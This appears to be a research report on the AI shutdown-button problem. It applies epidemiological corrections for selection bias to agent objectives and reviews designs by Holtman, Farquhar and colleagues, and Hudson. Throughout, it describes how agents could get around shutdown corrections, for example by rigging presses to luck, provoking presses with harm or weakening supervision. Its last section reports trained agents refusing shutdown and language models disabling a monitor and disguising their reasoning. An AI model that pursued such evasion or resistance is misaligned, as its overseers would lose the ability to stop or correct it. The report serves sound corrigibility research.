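The objection holds for subagents that condition on the button. Both would agree to leave it up, because the lottery win then falls among the cases the first subagent counts and outside those the second counts. With interventions instead, the plan changes neither subagent's score. The reply in the discussion makes the same point, that neither subagent believes anything can influence the button.

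The proposal still has the bad-bets problem. The reply suggests adding a third subagent that uses the true probabilities and cares only about making money from the other two. This should correct the AI's odds, but it might also restore the AI's incentive to influence the button, and the discussion doesn't settle whether it would.

If the default is to do nothing, and the shutdown subagent ranks no option above that, it will veto everything else. Another commenter worried about investments that lose 1 now and gain 10 in every later step, since a subagent that is sure of an early shutdown would count only the loss. The reply was that this depends on how designers write U_S. Neither subagent has a reason to protect the button either, because each already believes it knows the button's final position, so neither would object if the AI removed it.

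### Planning in a world without the button

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) has the agent plan in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, called the "planning world", and then carry out the chosen action in the real one. In the planning world, people can press the stop button but this doesn't stop the agent, though it does in the real world.

This deletes an arrow out of the button, whereas do(S = 0) deletes the arrows into it. Both solve the coin problem. In the planning world, the arm pushes the button after tails, the agent carries on and earns 0, and building the arm is worth 5.

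They differ on bets. The button is pressed as often in the planning world as in the real one, so the agent would correctly value Carey's coupon at 1 cent. But it would pay almost $1 for a worthless coupon that pays $1 if the agent is still working after a press. And if it owned a coupon that paid out when the button wasn't pressed, it would have a reason to keep people away from the button.

Holtman uses a similar method for an agent whose operators can replace its reward function through a terminal. An ordinary planner can earn a reward of 10 by making paperclips, or spend the time entering a function that gives 10^10000 at the next step. This planner would fight people for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. In Holtman's planning world, the current function scores all future steps, so entering a new one earns nothing and loses the 10 from paperclips. When the operators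 do change the function, the agent adopts the new one and plans again.

According to Holtman, this agent behaves exactly like an earlier one of his that used a balancing term, but its safety properties are easier to see. The discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* shows why that might help. A critic argued that Holtman's 2019 design, which also uses a balancing term, would build successors that resist shutdown, because the term cancels everything related to U_S before the button is pressed. The critic had not found a mistake in the proof, however. A defender replied that the agent is indifferent between successors that people can and cannot stop, and that it did not build the resistant kind in the simulations. Indifference seems a weak safeguard, since even a small gain in U_N could lead the agent to build a successor that resists shutdown.

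Holtman also describes reasons to control the button that remain in the planning world. An agent that wants paperclips might threaten to kill people unless they help make paperclips, and the threat would work better if the agent first blocked access to the stop button. Holtman's agent therefore has two other safeguards, which stop it after a fixed time or if its expected utility rises too high. A successful plan to coerce people might trigger the second, though Holtman treats this as luck.

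People in the planning world can also find that their controls do not work. In simulations that Holtman cites, they attack the agent because it has no working terminal, and these attacks affect what the agent does in the real world. A paperclip maker can also use the terminal as scrap metal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a cheaper supply of metal nearby.

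## What epidemiology's corrections would do for an agent

An agent needs a causal model of the button to plan as if the button stayed up. Epidemiologists' corrections work with the data left after patients have dropped out or died. Designers could apply them to an agent's log or to the score it maximises. Papers on agent design already do this with effects along chosen causal paths. The other applications below, to the coin and the arm, are original to this report.

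### Weighting the cases that remain

Inverse probability weighting lets each person who stayed in a study also stand in for similar people who left. Hernán and colleagues give the example of four untreated women of similar age and immune status, three of whom drop out. The remaining woman had a one in four chance of staying, so she gets a weight of 4. The weighted data describe a "pseudopopulation" in which nobody has dropped out.

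In the coin example, each toss without a press is weighted by one divided by the probability of no press after that result. When the programmers press with probability 0.1 after heads and 0.5 after tails, 100 tosses include 45 heads and 25 tails without a press, and their unweighted average is 6.43. Weighting each of these heads by 1/0.9 and each of these tails by 1/0.5 = 2 makes them count as 50 heads and 50 tails, so the weighted average is 5, the coin's true value.

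This works for any kind of luck L that leaves some chance of no press:

E[U_N · 1[S = 0] / P(S = 0 | L)] = E[U_N].

If selection keeps a fraction q of the worlds with a certain kind of luck, weighting those worlds by 1/q restores their original share. The formula also requires that, once L is known, a press provides no further information about U_N.

An agent that could calculate these weights before acting would know how often the coin lands tails, so it could average U_N over all cases instead. Weighting is more useful to designers who have only a log, but they can't use it if they have deleted the stopped episodes. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* points out that calculating the weights requires information about the people who dropped out, which researchers often lack. Designers would therefore need to record the action and the luck in every stopped episode, even if it has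 no payoff.

### Why not just compare like with like?

A simpler correction is stratification, which compares actions only among cases with the same recorded luck. Hernán and colleagues show that it fails when the treatment affects the recorded variable. In a variant of their HIV study, the treatment affects patients' symptoms, so comparing patients with the same symptoms means conditioning on a collider.

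The same thing can happen with a warning light. Suppose half of all episodes are lucky. A lucky episode is worth 10 and an unlucky one 0, and acting boldly changes neither the odds nor these values. The light comes on in every unlucky episode and, if the agent acts boldly, in half of the lucky ones too. Supervisors stop half of the episodes in which the light comes on.

| Average payoff in the log | Cautious | Bold |
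|---|---|---|
| Light off | 10 | 10 |
| Light on | 0 | 3.3 |
| All episodes, unweighted | 6.7 | 6 |
| All episodes, weighted | 5 | 5 |

Boldness looks harmless when the light is off and helpful when the light is on, because boldness turns the light on in some lucky episodes. Weighting, which counts each logged episode with the light on twice, gives the right answer for both actions because only the light affects whether supervisors press.

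### When weighting breaks down

Weighting fails for an arm that always presses after tails, because the log contains no tails to weight. Weighting makes the 45 unpressed heads count as 50, but the tails still count as nothing, so the weighted average is 10.

Designers could instead divide the weighted total by all 100 tosses, which gives 500/100 = 5. But that is right only because tails is worth 0. If the agent did damage worth −20 after tails and a press always followed, this method would still give 5, although the true value would be −5.

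An arm that occasionally fails leaves a few tails in the log, but the score is then unstable. Suppose the arm presses after 99.9 per cent of tails and never after heads, and nobody else presses. If 500 of 1,000 episodes are tails, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them remains in the log and the score is 10. There is a 30 per cent chance that exactly one remains, and its weight of 1,000 brings the score down to 3.3.

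Researchers often cap extreme weights to stabilize their estimates. In simulations of survival, *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found that capping reduced variation but introduced bias, because the people with extreme weights were often rare and informative. If designers capped the weights at 10, the arm's score would settle at about 9.9 no matter how long the log was.

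Weighting also fails if the designers have not recorded all the relevant luck. Hernán and colleagues warn that researchers can never be sure they have measured every factor that affects both selection and the outcome. Suppose an agent earns 10 if a recorded coin lands heads and another 10 if an unrecorded coin lands heads, so its prospects are worth 10. It builds an arm that presses after 80 per cent of tails on the unrecorded coin. The chance of no press is then 60 per cent whichever way the recorded coin lands, so every case gets the same weight and the weighting changes nothing. The score is 5 + 10 × 0.5/0.6, or about 13.3, instead of 10.

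An agent that maximises a weighted score therefore has a reason to look for luck that nobody recorded.

Even with correct weights, it can be unclear what the result means. Hernán and colleagues question the value of weighting when people leave a study by dying of something else. The weighted results of an Alzheimer's study, for example, would describe a population in which nobody dies of cancer or heart disease, and no known treatment could produce one. A world without presses is also ambiguous, because the button might be jammed or people might not want to press it. The log covers only people who chose not to press, so it provides little evidence about people who find that the button has failed. Those are the people who gave an agent that imagines a jammed button a reason to defend itself.

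### Effects among those who would survive either way

Weighting is meant to restore the missing cases. Principal stratification leaves them out, but excludes the same cases for every action under comparison. Frangakis and Rubin generalized the method in 2002. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces its use for handling deaths to a proposal by Robins in 1986.

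The method suits outcomes that death makes meaningless, such as quality of life two years after treatment. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes meeting the problem in the early 1990s as a consultant on a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. The company had been treating the scores of dead patients as missing data, as if those patients had scores that nobody had collected. Rubin instead divides patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. These are the numbers in his invented example:

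| Patients who would | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only if treated | 40% | 600 | – |
| Live only if untreated | 20% | – | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – |

The treatment saves more people than it kills, and it raises quality of life by 200 points for patients who would live either way. But the treated survivors average 700 points, compared with 750 for the untreated survivors, because two-thirds of the treated survivors are frail people whom the treatment saved. A researcher who compared survivors would conclude that the treatment lowers quality of life. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) represents this mistake as collider bias, with survival as the collider.

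In the coin example, the corresponding group is the set of worlds in which the button stays up whether the agent watches or builds the arm. If the programmers press 10 per cent of the time for their own reasons, this group makes up 45 per cent of worlds. The coin lands heads in all of them, so watching and building both score 10. If building the arm lowers the score by 1, building scores 9, so the agent watches.

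### The worlds that drop out of the comparison

The comparison leaves out every world where either action leads to a press. Suppose a plan does damage worth −20 after tails, people always press in response, and the plan earns 0.1 more than watching after heads. Nobody presses under either plan only in the heads worlds, so the comparison favors the damaging plan over watching by 10.1 to 10, even though the damaging plan's true value is about −5.

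Huang and Jiang (2026) describe the same danger in medicine in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*. They design rules for choosing treatments. A rule that does well for patients who would survive whichever treatment they received may kill others, so they allow only rules with a survival rate at least as high as a benchmark rule's.

The equivalent limit for an agent would rule out both the arm and the damaging plan, because both cause more presses than watching. But unlike a high survival rate for patients, a button that stays up is not good in itself, and an agent could meet the limit by stopping people from pressing it. Designers would do better to require that the chance of a press be neither higher nor lower than under the benchmark.

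Rubin objects to giving dead patients a quality of life of zero, because that builds a value judgement into the data. A button press differs from death at a deeper level, because in the standard model a stopped agent still has a definite U_N, namely the utility it would have obtained by carrying on. Applying principal stratification to the agent therefore discards values that designers could have used.

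### Preferences that run in a circle

Comparing plans in pairs can also make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose three worlds are equally likely and each of three plans leads to a press in one of them:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | press | 1 | 2 |
| Plan B | 2 | press | 1 |
| Plan C | 1 | 2 | press |

World 3 is the only world where plans A and B both avoid a press, and there A beats B by 2 to 1. In the same way, B beats C in world 1, and C beats A in world 2. An agent that starts with C would give up 0.1 to switch to B, another 0.1 to switch to A, and another 0.1 to return to C.

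According to *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015), medical trials with several treatments also usually involve many comparisons of interest, and the data alone do not determine any of them.

Judging every plan on the same group removes the circularity. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, do this for patients who receive a series of treatments. Two yes-or-no decisions give four possible courses of treatment. Each patient would either live or die under each course, so there are sixteen groups of patients. Park and colleagues judge every treatment rule by the group that would survive all four courses.

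With plans A, B and C, though, there is no world where the button stays unpressed under all three. The shared group shrinks as designers add plans, and it is empty if the agent can always press its own button. Designers would have to choose which plans define the group.

### Who belongs to the group?

Nobody can observe which patients would survive under both treatments, because each patient receives only one. Statisticians disagree about whether this makes the method unusable. A panel discussion in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* covered an HIV vaccine's effect on people who would catch the virus with or without it. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that "you have no idea who those individuals are". Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which his team had chosen for the main analysis of a major trial.

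Park and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming principal ignorability. This implies that patients who would survive any treatment do as well on average as all survivors with the same recorded history and treatment. The assumption fails in the coin example unless the recorded history includes how the coin landed. Without that record, designers would score each action by the average over all its unpressed cases, and the agent would again build the arm.

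An agent that plans with a causal model can work out which worlds belong to the group, but the model may be wrong in ways that no test would reveal. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* stresses that principal stratification depends on assumptions about two treatments at once, which no real experiment could refute. Suppose each of two actions leads to a press half the time. In one model they do so in the same worlds, and in another in opposite worlds. Both models predict the same results for every experiment, but the worlds where both actions lead to a press make up half of all worlds in the first model and none in the second.

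### Effects along chosen paths

Another family of methods estimates how a treatment would affect the outcome if some of its causal paths were closed. The simplest, the controlled direct effect, compares treatments while an intervention holds another variable fixed. With the button held up, the comparison uses the first term of causal indifference, E[U_N | do(S = 0)], which is 5 for both actions.

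A path-specific effect instead lets the other variable take the value it would have had under a default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general way of designing agents. They are concerned with what they call "delicate" parts of the world, for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate actions can easily harm. People's political beliefs are an example. Their method has three steps:

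1. Choose a default action, preferably from a policy that designers trust.
2. Work out what the delicate part would be like after the default action.
3. Score each possible action as if the delicate part were like that, while everything else responds to the action as usual.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

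Carey and Everitt class Taylor's proposal, causal indifference, as a special case of this method, and Farquhar and colleagues list it among the earlier work that theirs generalises. Published work therefore already links these medical concepts to the shutdown button.

Suppose designers apply the method to the plain combination of U_N and U_S, treating the button as the delicate part and watching as the default. Shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers press the button 10 per cent of the time. Watching earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. Without the method, building the arm would earn 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7. With the method, the agent scores the arm as if the programmers would press the button exactly when they would have pressed it if the agent had only watched, so the arm also earns 4.9.

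Unlike causal indifference, this version keeps the real odds of a button press under the default. The agent therefore values coupons at about the right odds, as Carey's agent did when it learned from the finger on the button. Like that agent, it may stop preparing for shutdown if its model is mistaken. Once somebody has pressed the button, though, the agent's next decision starts from a world with the button down, so it shuts down even if its own accident caused the press. The policy counterfactual would have let it carry on in that case.

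### Influence without an incentive

Removing an agent's incentive to control something does not stop the agent from affecting it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

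Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. The researchers point out that earlier proposals of this kind also rely on stability, which had not been acknowledged.

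A shutdown button may not be stable in this sense. An agent that writes very long reports only because its work is complicated may leave its supervisors too tired to notice a problem. The path-specific score would not count this effect for or against the reports.

Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot determine these effects beyond a single time step. Designers must add assumptions, which are easiest to justify in a simulator they built themselves.

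Designers could overlook the arm if they relied only on a rule that Farquhar and colleagues take from Everitt and colleagues. Under this rule, a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from the action to that variable and on to utility. In the diagram of the coin, arrows lead from the action to the button but not from the button to U_N, so by this rule there is no incentive to control the button. But the rule applies to agents that average utility over all cases. An agent that averages only over the cases without a press can also gain through a path whose arrows meet at the button.

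### Splitting an action in two

Gonçalves and colleagues mention a newer alternative to principal stratification, the conditional separable effect, which Stensrud and colleagues proposed. It applies when a treatment has one component that affects survival and another that affects only the outcome. For example, a pill might have one ingredient that prolongs life and another that relieves pain. Researchers could give everyone the first ingredient and only half of them the second. The same kinds of people would then survive in both halves, so comparing the survivors would be fair. According to *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, this approach has an advantage over principal stratification because researchers could in principle test its assumptions by running such a trial.

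We can split the effect of building the arm in a similar way. Suppose the arm uses up 1 unit of material, which lowers U_N, and has a lever that connects it to the button. If the lever is not connected, building scores 4 and watching scores 5. If the lever is connected whether the agent builds or watches, the button goes unpressed only on heads, and the scores are 9 and 10. Building scores 1 less than watching either way, so the agent has no reason to build the arm.

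Other plans are harder to split into parts with separate effects. When an agent does damage to frighten people into pressing the button, the damage both lowers U_N and causes the press. Designers can't compare the damage with and without its effect on the button, because nobody can do the damage without alarming people. They would have to restrict an agent scored by separable effects to actions they know how to split, which may rule out most of its dealings with people.

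### When a log is enough

All these methods need something besides the selected data. In 2014, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl worked out when researchers can do without it. With only the selected cases and a causal diagram, researchers can recover how an outcome depends on a treatment in the whole population only if the outcome is independent of selection given the treatment.

The coin example fails this test whenever the coin's result determines whether a press happens. If the agent built the arm, its log contains only heads, each worth 10. The log would be the same whether tails were worth 0 or −1,000, so nobody could calculate the true average from it.

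Outside information can help correct the bias. In the softer case, the log contains 45 heads worth 10 and 25 tails worth 0. Designers who know that the coin is fair can give each face half of the total weight and get an average of 5, even if they know nothing about when the programmers press. This works only if the log contains some tails.

Outside information also allows a simple check. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* suggests comparing people in a sample with the population they came from. An agent's designers could similarly compare luck in the unpressed cases with luck overall. In the softer case, 64 per cent of the unpressed tosses are heads, and in the case with the arm, all of them are, so both would raise suspicion. The paper warns that a match does not prove there is no bias. The agent with two coins would pass the check, because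 its recorded coin lands heads half the time in the unpressed cases too.

### Bounds as an audit

When designers can't remove the bias, they may still be able to limit how large it could be. Suppose U_N can never fall below some minimum m. The worst possibility is that every case with a press would have yielded m, so

E[U_N] ≥ P(S = 0) · E[U_N | S = 0] + P(S = 1) · m.

| | Chance of a press | Score without correction | Lowest possible true value | True value |
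|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the coin | 10% | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Programmers press more after tails | 30% | 6.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Building the arm | 55% | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Lottery ticket and device | nearly 100% | 999,999 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The minimum is 0 for the coin and −1 for the ticket. An auditor who saw only the second column might approve the lottery plan. The third column shows that the plan guarantees nothing better than a loss of 0.9, so the auditor should prefer 900,000 for certain.

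Huang and Jiang derive tighter bounds for the patients who would survive with or without treatment, assuming that treatment never kills anyone. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients would survive without treatment and 80 with it, and 56 of those 80 recover well. Treatment saved 20 of the 80, and the other 60 would have lived anyway. If all 20 recovered well, then so did 36 of the other 60, which is 60 per cent. If none of the 20 did, then 56 of the other 60 did, which is 93 per cent. The share of those 60 who recover well with treatment is therefore between 60 and 93 per cent.

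The same reasoning works on the log of bold and cautious episodes in which supervisors stopped every unlucky bold one. Boldness only adds presses, so the shared group is the half of worlds where even a bold episode survives. Bold episodes in this group average 10. The log contains all the cautious episodes, but designers can't tell which half of them belong to the group, so the cautious average could be anything from 0 to 10. The advantage of boldness is also between 0 and 10, and because that range includes 0, a careful auditor would not conclude that boldness helps.

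Smith and VanderWeele's 2019 paper gives another kind of bound, which depends on how strongly an unmeasured factor is connected with selection and with the outcome. Researchers can ask whether a factor strong enough to explain their result is plausible. This check is less reassuring for an agent, because the agent can make the connection between luck and the button as strong as it likes.

A bound can be useful for checking plans but harmful as the agent's objective. An agent that maximised the lowest possible value would treat every press as the worst possible outcome, so it would have a reason to keep people away from the button. Designers could cause a similar problem by retraining an agent until its plans passed the audit, since they might only be selecting plans with errors that the audit misses.

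The table gives each correction's result for the coin and how an agent could get around that correction. Shutdown is worth 4, the arm always works, and using it carries no penalty.

| Correction | Assumption | Watch / build | How an agent could defeat it | Application to the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Every kind of luck sometimes goes unpressed, and designers record all relevant luck | 5 / 10 | Make a press certain after bad luck, or tie it to unrecorded luck | This report's own |
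| Principal stratification | Designers can tell which worlds stay unpressed under both actions | 10 / 10 | Do harm only in worlds that end in a press | This report's own |
| Controlled direct effect | Holding the button up changes nothing else that matters | 5 / 5 | Make bets or contracts depend on the button | In print, as causal indifference |
| Path-specific effect | The default is sound, and side effects on the button are harmless | 4.9 / 4.9 | Choose plans whose side effects happen to weaken supervision | In print; the coin example is this report's own |
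| Separable effect | Each action splits into a part that affects the button and a part that affects utility | 5 / 5 | Use harm that itself provokes the press | This report's own |
| Outside data on luck | The log contains every kind of luck | 5 / no answer | Remove one kind of luck from the log | This report's own |
| Worst-case bound | U_N has a known minimum | At least 4.5 / at least 4.5 | Prevent presses, if the bound becomes the objective | This report's own |

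## Experiments with artificial agents

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent that could make its own shutdown depend on bad luck. The closest is Holtman's car factory simulation, in which the agent with the 2015 compensation built the arm and took bad gambles. But that agent planned its best action using an objective and a world model that it was given. An agent that learns by trial and error might never discover this strategy. Evaluations such as *ShutdownMod* test for a different fault, resistance to shutdown.

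The closest evidence from trained systems concerns policies (rules for choosing actions) that imitate what past agents did before reaching a high score. Both the action and chance affect the score, which makes it a collider, and these policies copy gambles that happened to succeed.

### Imitating the winners

Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, is trained on a log of past episodes to predict each action from the situation and the episode's final score. Designers then specify a high score, and the system does what past agents usually did in episodes that ended that well.

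Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on a gambling task with three actions. One action always scores 1. Another scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third is a gamble that never scores 1. If the agent that generated the data chose at random, a third of the episodes that scored 1 came from the −2.5 gamble. A policy trained to imitate episodes that scored 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. A larger dataset would not help, because the policy would still imitate the gamble only from episodes in which it scored 1.

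Paster and colleagues also tried two games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 per cent chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and part of the log came from a player who always played there. In a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent earned a reward of 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table gives the best average scores, where 1 is the most any policy could achieve. Conservative Q-Learning estimates the value of each action instead of imitating episodes, and ESPER is their proposed remedy.

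| Task | Conditioned on the score | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, the score-conditioned policy averaged no more than 0.2. In the game 2048, using all 5 million logged steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve that policy.

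ESPER first sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict how the environment will respond to an action. It then replaces each episode's score with the average for its group and trains the policy on those averages. In the gambling task, a group might contain every episode with the same gamble, so winning bets get the same low score as losing ones. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the environment's odds unchanged. In causal terms, conditioning on the target must not open a path between the action and luck.

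Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give a starker example. One action always earns 10, and another has a 1 per cent chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always picks the second action and earns 1 on average. Their remedy is to condition the policy on a learned summary of how the episode went. Training penalises the summary for any information about later events beyond what the past and the chosen action provide. A separate model estimates the average score for each summary, and the policy uses the summary with the highest estimate.

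Yang and colleagues tested this on two slot machines. Suppose the better machine pays 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 10 per cent, but the past agent played the better one only 10 per cent of the time. Each machine then accounts for half the wins in the log of that agent's play. A policy that imitates wins plays each machine equally often and wins half the time, while their method came close to the best possible result. On a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, their method had no clear advantage when the log came from a fairly good player. When 70 per cent of the logged actions were random, Decision Transformer did little better than copying the log, but their method still performed reasonably well. It also generally did better on simulated robots with random disturbances.

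### When imitating success is safe

Imitating wins on the slot machines was far from optimal, but it still raised the success rate from the past agent's 18 per cent to 50. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successful episodes never lowers the success rate. In a single decision, the share of each action changes by a simple rule:

new share = old share × (the action's success rate ÷ the average success rate).

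The agent still copies lucky successes, but it copies an action only as often as that action succeeds. The improvement can be tiny. If two machines pay out 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the past agent played them equally, imitation raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy in a broad class of problems. With these two machines, it would take about 230 rounds before the policy played the better one 99 per cent of the time.

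The guarantee holds only if "success" means what the designers want. Designers often use a high score as a substitute, and the guarantee can then fail. Russo gives an example with 100 machines. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, mostly in amounts near 0 or 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Imitating episodes above a moderately high score favors the reliable machine. A very high threshold favors the volatile machines, and the new policy does worse than the old one because it copies the actions of lucky episodes but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

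Putting the failures back into the training data does not always solve the problem. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) study training that imitates successes and also pushes the probability of successful actions above that of failed ones by a set margin. For single decisions, this does at least as well as imitating successes alone if the margin is large enough and the successes have enough weight. With a small margin, it can do worse. They also construct a multi-step task in which imitating successes alone does better at every setting.

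Small samples can cause errors involving luck even without a collider. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a way of training language-model agents that compares actions taken in the same situation. Suppose a good action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the agent tries it nine times, while a bad action succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the agent tries it once. The bad action gets more credit if it succeeds and the good one fails at least once, which has a 17 per cent chance of happening. Unlike the bias in the gambling task, this error shrinks as the agent tries each action more often.

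Chance outcomes can also bias language-model agents through the notes they write for themselves. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models 256 simulated tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. When the better tool had failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson about the run. A new session of the same model, given the lesson and both tools' full records, then chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when given an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was over four times as large when the records did not say that failures were independent, but in those cases avoiding a tool that has just failed is not clearly a mistake. Lessons written after the worse tool succeeded by luck had little measurable effect, so these models did not show the same attraction to lucky gambles as the score-conditioned policies.

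Selection bias in data can also mislead language-model agents. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 such agents designed drones using data about surviving drones. The best agent's drones survived 68 per cent of the time, although 78 to 85 per cent was possible. That agent used Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models may do better.

### A high score and a selected objective

Conditioning on a score differs from conditioning on which objective applies. Suppose a log contains 100 episodes of watching the coin and 100 of building the arm, and the programmers also press 10 per cent of the time for their own reasons. Among the episodes without a press, watching produced 45 heads and 45 tails, while building produced 45 heads and no tails. A policy conditioned on a score of 10 imitates the 90 episodes that came up heads, so it builds the arm only half the time. An agent that averages the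 scores of all episodes without a press values watching at 5 and building at 10, so it always builds.

The result is reversed when there is no button and the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 100. The policy conditioned on a return of 100 takes the gamble, while the averaging agent takes the guaranteed 10 because its average includes every episode.

The score-conditioned policy chooses actions according to how often they preceded the chosen score. The averaging agent instead rates an action by how well it did in the selected cases, however rare they were, which is why the lottery ticket with its device scored 999,999. Only the averaging agent gains by creating a new link between luck and selection, since a policy that imitates a log has no incentive to build a device that the log does not contain. The experiments with scores therefore show that conditioning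 on a collider can mislead a trained system, but they do not show that a trained system would set up the collider itself.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, which first appeared in 2025 and which Hudson revised in August 2026, is the design that lets an agent refuse updates, including shutdown, without penalty. It conditions on a part of the agent's own action:

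1. Every action includes a choice to accept or refuse updates sent through an official channel.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total reward it would earn under the original goal if it took that action, refused updates and went on pursuing the goal.
3. The agent receives this prediction as its reward whether it accepts or refuses, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.
4. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, because the prediction already covers the future.

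If Q(a, refuse) is the prediction for action a, the rewards are

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ.

Suppose a target is worth 10, and the direct route to it crosses a tile that has a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown signal. A detour to a button that disables the signal costs 1. With a bonus of 1, the rewards are:

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
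| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 1 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 10 |

An agent that cannot refuse takes the detour under the original goal, because 9 is more than 1. Under the transformed goal, the best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any shutdown on the way.

Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance until an update arrives, and that no other goal that accepts updates does better by the standard of the original one. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot raise the reward by tampering with its own goal. The agent is still indifferent to blocking updates if doing so carries no penalty, so designers have to ensure that interference carries at least a small one. An extended version covers helpers that the agent builds, but designers must be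 able to list the actions that create update-resistant helpers.

Conditioning the prediction on refusal does not necessarily open a path through a collider. In the coin example, the agent decides whether to refuse before the coin lands, so how it lands does not cause the refusal. Conditioning on refusal then gives the same result as intervening to make the agent refuse. Building the arm and watching the coin are both worth 5, as in Holtman's planning world.

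The bias could return if luck affected refusals in the data the agent learns from. If past agents refused mainly when things were going well, for reasons the log does not record, the episodes with refusals would be unusually lucky and the predictions learned from them would be too high. Hudson suggests that, during training, a choice to accept should take effect only with some probability. If whether it takes effect is decided at random, it cannot depend on how lucky the episode is.

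In practice, refusing must also leave the agent no worse off. If people would smash a machine that refused, the agent has a reason to prevent the request, just like an agent that imagines a jammed button. As with the outcome-by-outcome compensation, the agent has no reason to avoid a plan that people would stop.

### Hudson's results

Hudson trained agents in a small grid where they earned a reward of 32 for reaching a target. On the way they had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one of the signals used the official channel. The agents could disable each signal with a separate button. Hudson wanted them to disable the unofficial signal and accept the official one. The table shows how 64 trained agents of each kind dealt with the official signal when both tiles were active at the start.

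| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the official signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Refusal impossible | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The signal came only 90 per cent of the time, so 89 per cent is close to the highest possible acceptance rate. When the official signal was off from the start, all the agents with the transformed goal reached the target.

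In another grid, agents earned rewards for picking any fruit, but picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95 to 98 per cent of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard agents accepted about 5 per cent. With a large reward for accepting, the rate was nearly as high when fruit was plentiful, at 96 per cent, but fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce. Agents that could not refuse updates mostly learned to avoid the fruit that triggered them.

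Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they switched it off 1 per cent of the time, and the share of attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 90 per cent of the time, as the original goal required.

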